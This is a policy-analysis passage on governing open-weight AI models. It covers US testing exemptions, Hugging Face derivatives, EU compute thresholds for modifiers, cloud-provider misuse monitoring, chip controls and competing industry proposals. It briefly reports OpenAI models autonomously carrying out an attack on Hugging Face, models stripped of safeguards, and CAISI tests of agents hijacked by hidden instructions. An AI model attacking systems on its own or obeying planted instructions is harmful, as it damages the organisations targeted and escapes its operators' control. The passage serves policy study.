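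On August 4, the administration told leading developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary testing program. Press accounts differ on which models are exempt. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) describes an exemption for Chinese models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes one for models made by US companies. *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, makes no distinction, so the exemption probably covers both. This is hard to check because the White House had no plans to publish the testing framework.

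The exemption removes a check where it would matter most, because a developer can still act on a bad result after releasing a closed model but cannot recall published weights. A reasonable argument for the exemption is that American officials cannot make Chinese companies take part in a voluntary program, so testing before release would mainly burden the American developers that the administration wants to encourage. The government can also test a published model without anyone's permission, though too late to influence its release.

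Five Democratic senators asked President Trump in August to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American-made models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. In early December, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI development, which listed five elements that legislation should include.

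### Repositories and hosts

A repository such as Hugging Face can see who uploads a model, which base model the uploader names, and how often people download it. It can delete a file or require users to identify themselves before downloading it. It cannot see what happens on a user's computer, and deletion does not affect copies that people already have. Webster expects that a company ordered by a government to withdraw published weights might comply by taking them off its main pages, and that this would have no practical effect.

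Repositories also allow many models that people have deliberately stripped of their safeguards. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues counted thousands of them on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Taking these models down would make misuse less convenient for people with little skill, but anyone able to fine-tune a model could make another.

A ban on a Chinese model would work best against hosting companies, because they process every request and can stop offering the model. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks are among those that offer such models, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy paper from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. Business customers would probably have to switch quickly. But an attacker with a private copy could carry on as before, and hosts in other countries could keep serving the model.

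A ban on a named model would also have to define which derivatives it covers. Qwen has more than 150,000 derivatives, and the Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open-weight releases of 2026 are based on Chinese models. A ban that included derivatives would affect these American products, but if derivatives were exempt, a company could avoid the ban by fine-tuning the model slightly and renaming it.

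### People who modify models

In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission said that someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new model, with the duties of a developer, if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission calls this criterion indicative.

For Heron-70B, the invented model from the previous section, the threshold would be:

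(6.3 × 10²⁴) / 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 6 × 70 billion FLOP per token, a modifier would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The company's $6,000 fine-tuning run used about 0.1 percent of the original training compute. At the same price per FLOP, reaching the threshold would cost about $2 million.

Real enhancements also fall far below it:

| Enhancement | Share of original training compute | How many times more compute it would take to reach one third |
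|---|---|---|
| New prompt or scaffold | 0 | Not applicable |
| Retraining the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* | 0.06% | about 560 |
| Toolformer | about 0.1% | about 330 |
| Orca | about 2.5% | about 13 |
| Most expensive technique in the 2023 survey | about 10% | about 3 |

Scaffolds are the clearest case of an enhancement that a threshold based on training compute could not cover, however low the Commission set it. Installing StarHarness, for example, produces a large gain without any training.

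Modifiers often do not know how much compute the original developer used. In that case, the guidelines use one third of the Act's own thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. The second figure is much stricter for a large base model, but DeepSWE's reinforcement learning probably stayed below it, using about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP if its chips averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

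Because the threshold is a share of the original compute, a modifier can do more training on a larger base model without becoming a provider, even though larger models are generally more capable to begin with. Several teams could also exceed the one-third threshold together without any one of them passing it. If four teams in turn each added 10 percent of the original compute, the final model would have received 40 percent.

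The rule makes sense for its legal purpose, because a company that adapts a model to write medical notes should not have to produce all the documentation expected of the company that trained it. But a regulator concerned about misuse needs to know what the modified model can do, and the threshold measures only the amount of work that went into modifying it.

Goemans and colleagues suggest a different approach, which they call system governance. Where a product is much more capable than the model inside it, for example in coding or cybersecurity, the company that built the product would test it and add safeguards. They concede that these companies are hard to pick out from the many that build on models, most of which add little to what a model can do.

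Repositories could run inexpensive tests on popular derivatives. The 200 most popular models on Hugging Face account for about half of all downloads, so a small program could cover much of ordinary use. Regulators would learn less from it about deliberate misuse, since a dangerous derivative might have only a few dozen downloads, or its maker might never publish it.

### Cloud providers

People who cannot afford the hardware for a large model usually rent it, so the cloud provider could in principle notice misuse. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The provider could verify its customers' identities, as banks do, scan selected activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computation, such as the heavy use that might accompany a large search for software flaws.

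How much a provider can see depends on what it sells. A company that runs the model for its customers can check requests automatically and keep logs only when the check finds strong signs of misuse. A company that only rents out chips may not know which program is running on them. Scanning that work without exposing customers' data would require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it.

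Each signal is weak on its own because misuse is rare. Suppose that 10 of a provider's million customers are planning an attack, and that a classifier flags 9 of them along with 0.1 percent of everyone else. The provider then has to investigate about 1,000 innocent customers to find the 9 attackers. Now suppose it investigates only flagged customers who also show a spike in computation, which happens with 80 percent of attackers and 1 percent of others:

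attackers: 9 × 0.8 ≈ 7

innocent customers: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

Writing about attacks and using a lot of computation are both possible signs of misuse, but legitimate security testers would show them too. Goemans and colleagues propose checking whether the activity fits a verified customer's known work before anyone reads the logs. They think combining methods is the most promising approach, but doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Misuse might also need too little computation to stand out.

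A US rule that took effect on November 16, 2026 controls cloud computing for a different purpose, to keep Chinese companies from training models on American chips in other countries. Overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba have to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Suppliers also need a license to sell advanced chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

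This could slow the development of large new base models, but it would hardly affect enhancement. The training runs for *s1* and DeepSWE needed only 16 and 64 chips. Even a complete training run could fit under the limit if the company were patient:

330 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 2.9 million chip-hours a year

DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours to train DeepSeek-V3. A company could train a model of that size in about a year without exceeding the equivalent of 330 chips, or sooner if its chips were faster than DeepSeek's. By then, the model would be well behind the leading ones, which use far more compute.

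Nobody can monitor private hardware in this way, whether it is a laptop running a small model or a company's own server running a trillion-parameter one.

### The targets of misuse

At the end of the chain, defenders can protect potential targets and the resources an attacker would need. Goemans and colleagues call this societal resilience and treat it as a complement to other controls, which cannot remove the risk entirely. It is especially useful for open weights because a repaired flaw stays repaired whether the attacker uses Kimi, Llama or a little-known derivative.

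In biology, suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA provide a physical checkpoint. Someone who wants to build a virus from a digital sequence generally needs this material, and suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences and find out who is buying. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, the United States had a national policy on nucleic acid screening by late November 2026. Suppliers can refuse an order, but they cannot see the planning that came before it. A buyer can also avoid the check by finding a supplier, perhaps in another country, that does not screen.

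In cybersecurity, operators can repair software, watch their networks for intruders and limit how far intruders can move. UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so such measures might stop some attacks that succeeded in its tests. These defenses are already needed. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries.

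Defenders can use open-weight models too. The best-known example is Hugging Face's response to an autonomous attack, which the company announced on July 16, 2026, that it had detected. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Hugging Face's team analyzed the attack with its own copy of GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on closed models had blocked its requests.

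The case supports two arguments for openness. Keeping weights private did not prevent the attack, which came from closed models, and the defenders could finish their work because no outside company could refuse them. But a closed developer could also supply a capable model that would do this work by approving security teams in advance. Open weights are more dependable in an emergency because a team that already has a copy does not have to wait for approval, though attackers have the same advantage.

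### How the main proposals hold up

Any policy on open weights has to deal with the fact that nobody can recall public copies and that one country's limits do not bind developers in other countries.

The industry letter that Microsoft published in July acknowledges that released weights are beyond their developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its signatories, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Meta, nevertheless oppose a prohibition. They argue that defenders need models comparable to attackers', that outsiders can find and fix problems in open-weight models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, give startups and researchers access to computing power, and avoid premature restrictions.

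The second fact helps their case considerably. If only the United States restricted releases, users could switch to Chinese models, and American developers would lose influence over the models people use. The letter is weaker on irreversible harm. It favors protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which suits a product that a company can recall, but the public would already have an open-weight model before anyone had demonstrated the harm. The Decoder points out that many signatories have commercial interests in open-weight models, although this does not make their arguments wrong.

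Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A few days after the letter appeared, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" on such models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants controls on chips, action against illicit distillation, and testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His main worry is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States has. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would not prevent this, since such a government could keep its best model secret. He also worries about biology, where attacking may be much easier than defending.

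Testing before release can help because it takes place while the developer can still withhold the weights. However, a US law could not require it of foreign developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. Chip controls reach these developers because American companies supply the most advanced chips, but the controls act slowly and people can evade them. The White House accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example. Chip controls also don't affect models that are already public.

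Amodei's critics also see self-interest here. Anthropic and OpenAI privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which are cheaper than their own, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. That seems to conflict with Amodei's public statement, though restrictions need not mean a ban. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the company's cyber concerns credible but warns that limits on access may favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

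Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American models. The Manhattan Institute blames this partly on the irregular timing of American releases. Leading American developers want an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute supports granting the exemption if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also calls for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

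This could improve safety for ordinary users. In tests by CAISI in 2025, agents built on DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked by someone else's hidden instructions than agents built on leading American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. A built-in defense of this kind can last after release because users want to keep it, whereas people who want to misuse a model have a reason to remove its refusal training.

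An attacker can still choose the most useful model available, whichever country leads in downloads. Every scheduled release would also be permanent, and a fixed date would pressure evaluators to approve a model. The proposal therefore depends on whether evaluators could postpone a release without the company losing its exemption. The institute admits that it may be hard to find models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the developer's secrets.

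Another group would accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and use the capability lag to prepare. One example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. If comparable open-weight models arrive four to seven months later, defenders have that long to find and repair flaws.

This plan fits both facts better than the others because it does not require recalling copies or getting foreign developers to cooperate. Whether there is enough time depends on how fast organizations install patches. Suppose a million systems are vulnerable, and half of those still vulnerable are patched every two months. After four months, 250,000 would still be vulnerable, and after seven months, about 90,000. Old equipment that nobody maintains may never be patched.

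The lag can also disappear if a leading developer publishes its best model immediately, or if a new scaffold brings an existing open-weight model up to the dangerous level before defenders are ready. A program like Glasswing would benefit selected organizations first, while small companies and foreign hospitals might get no access. In biology, months of warning may not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine, so defenders would have to start before any model reached the dangerous level.
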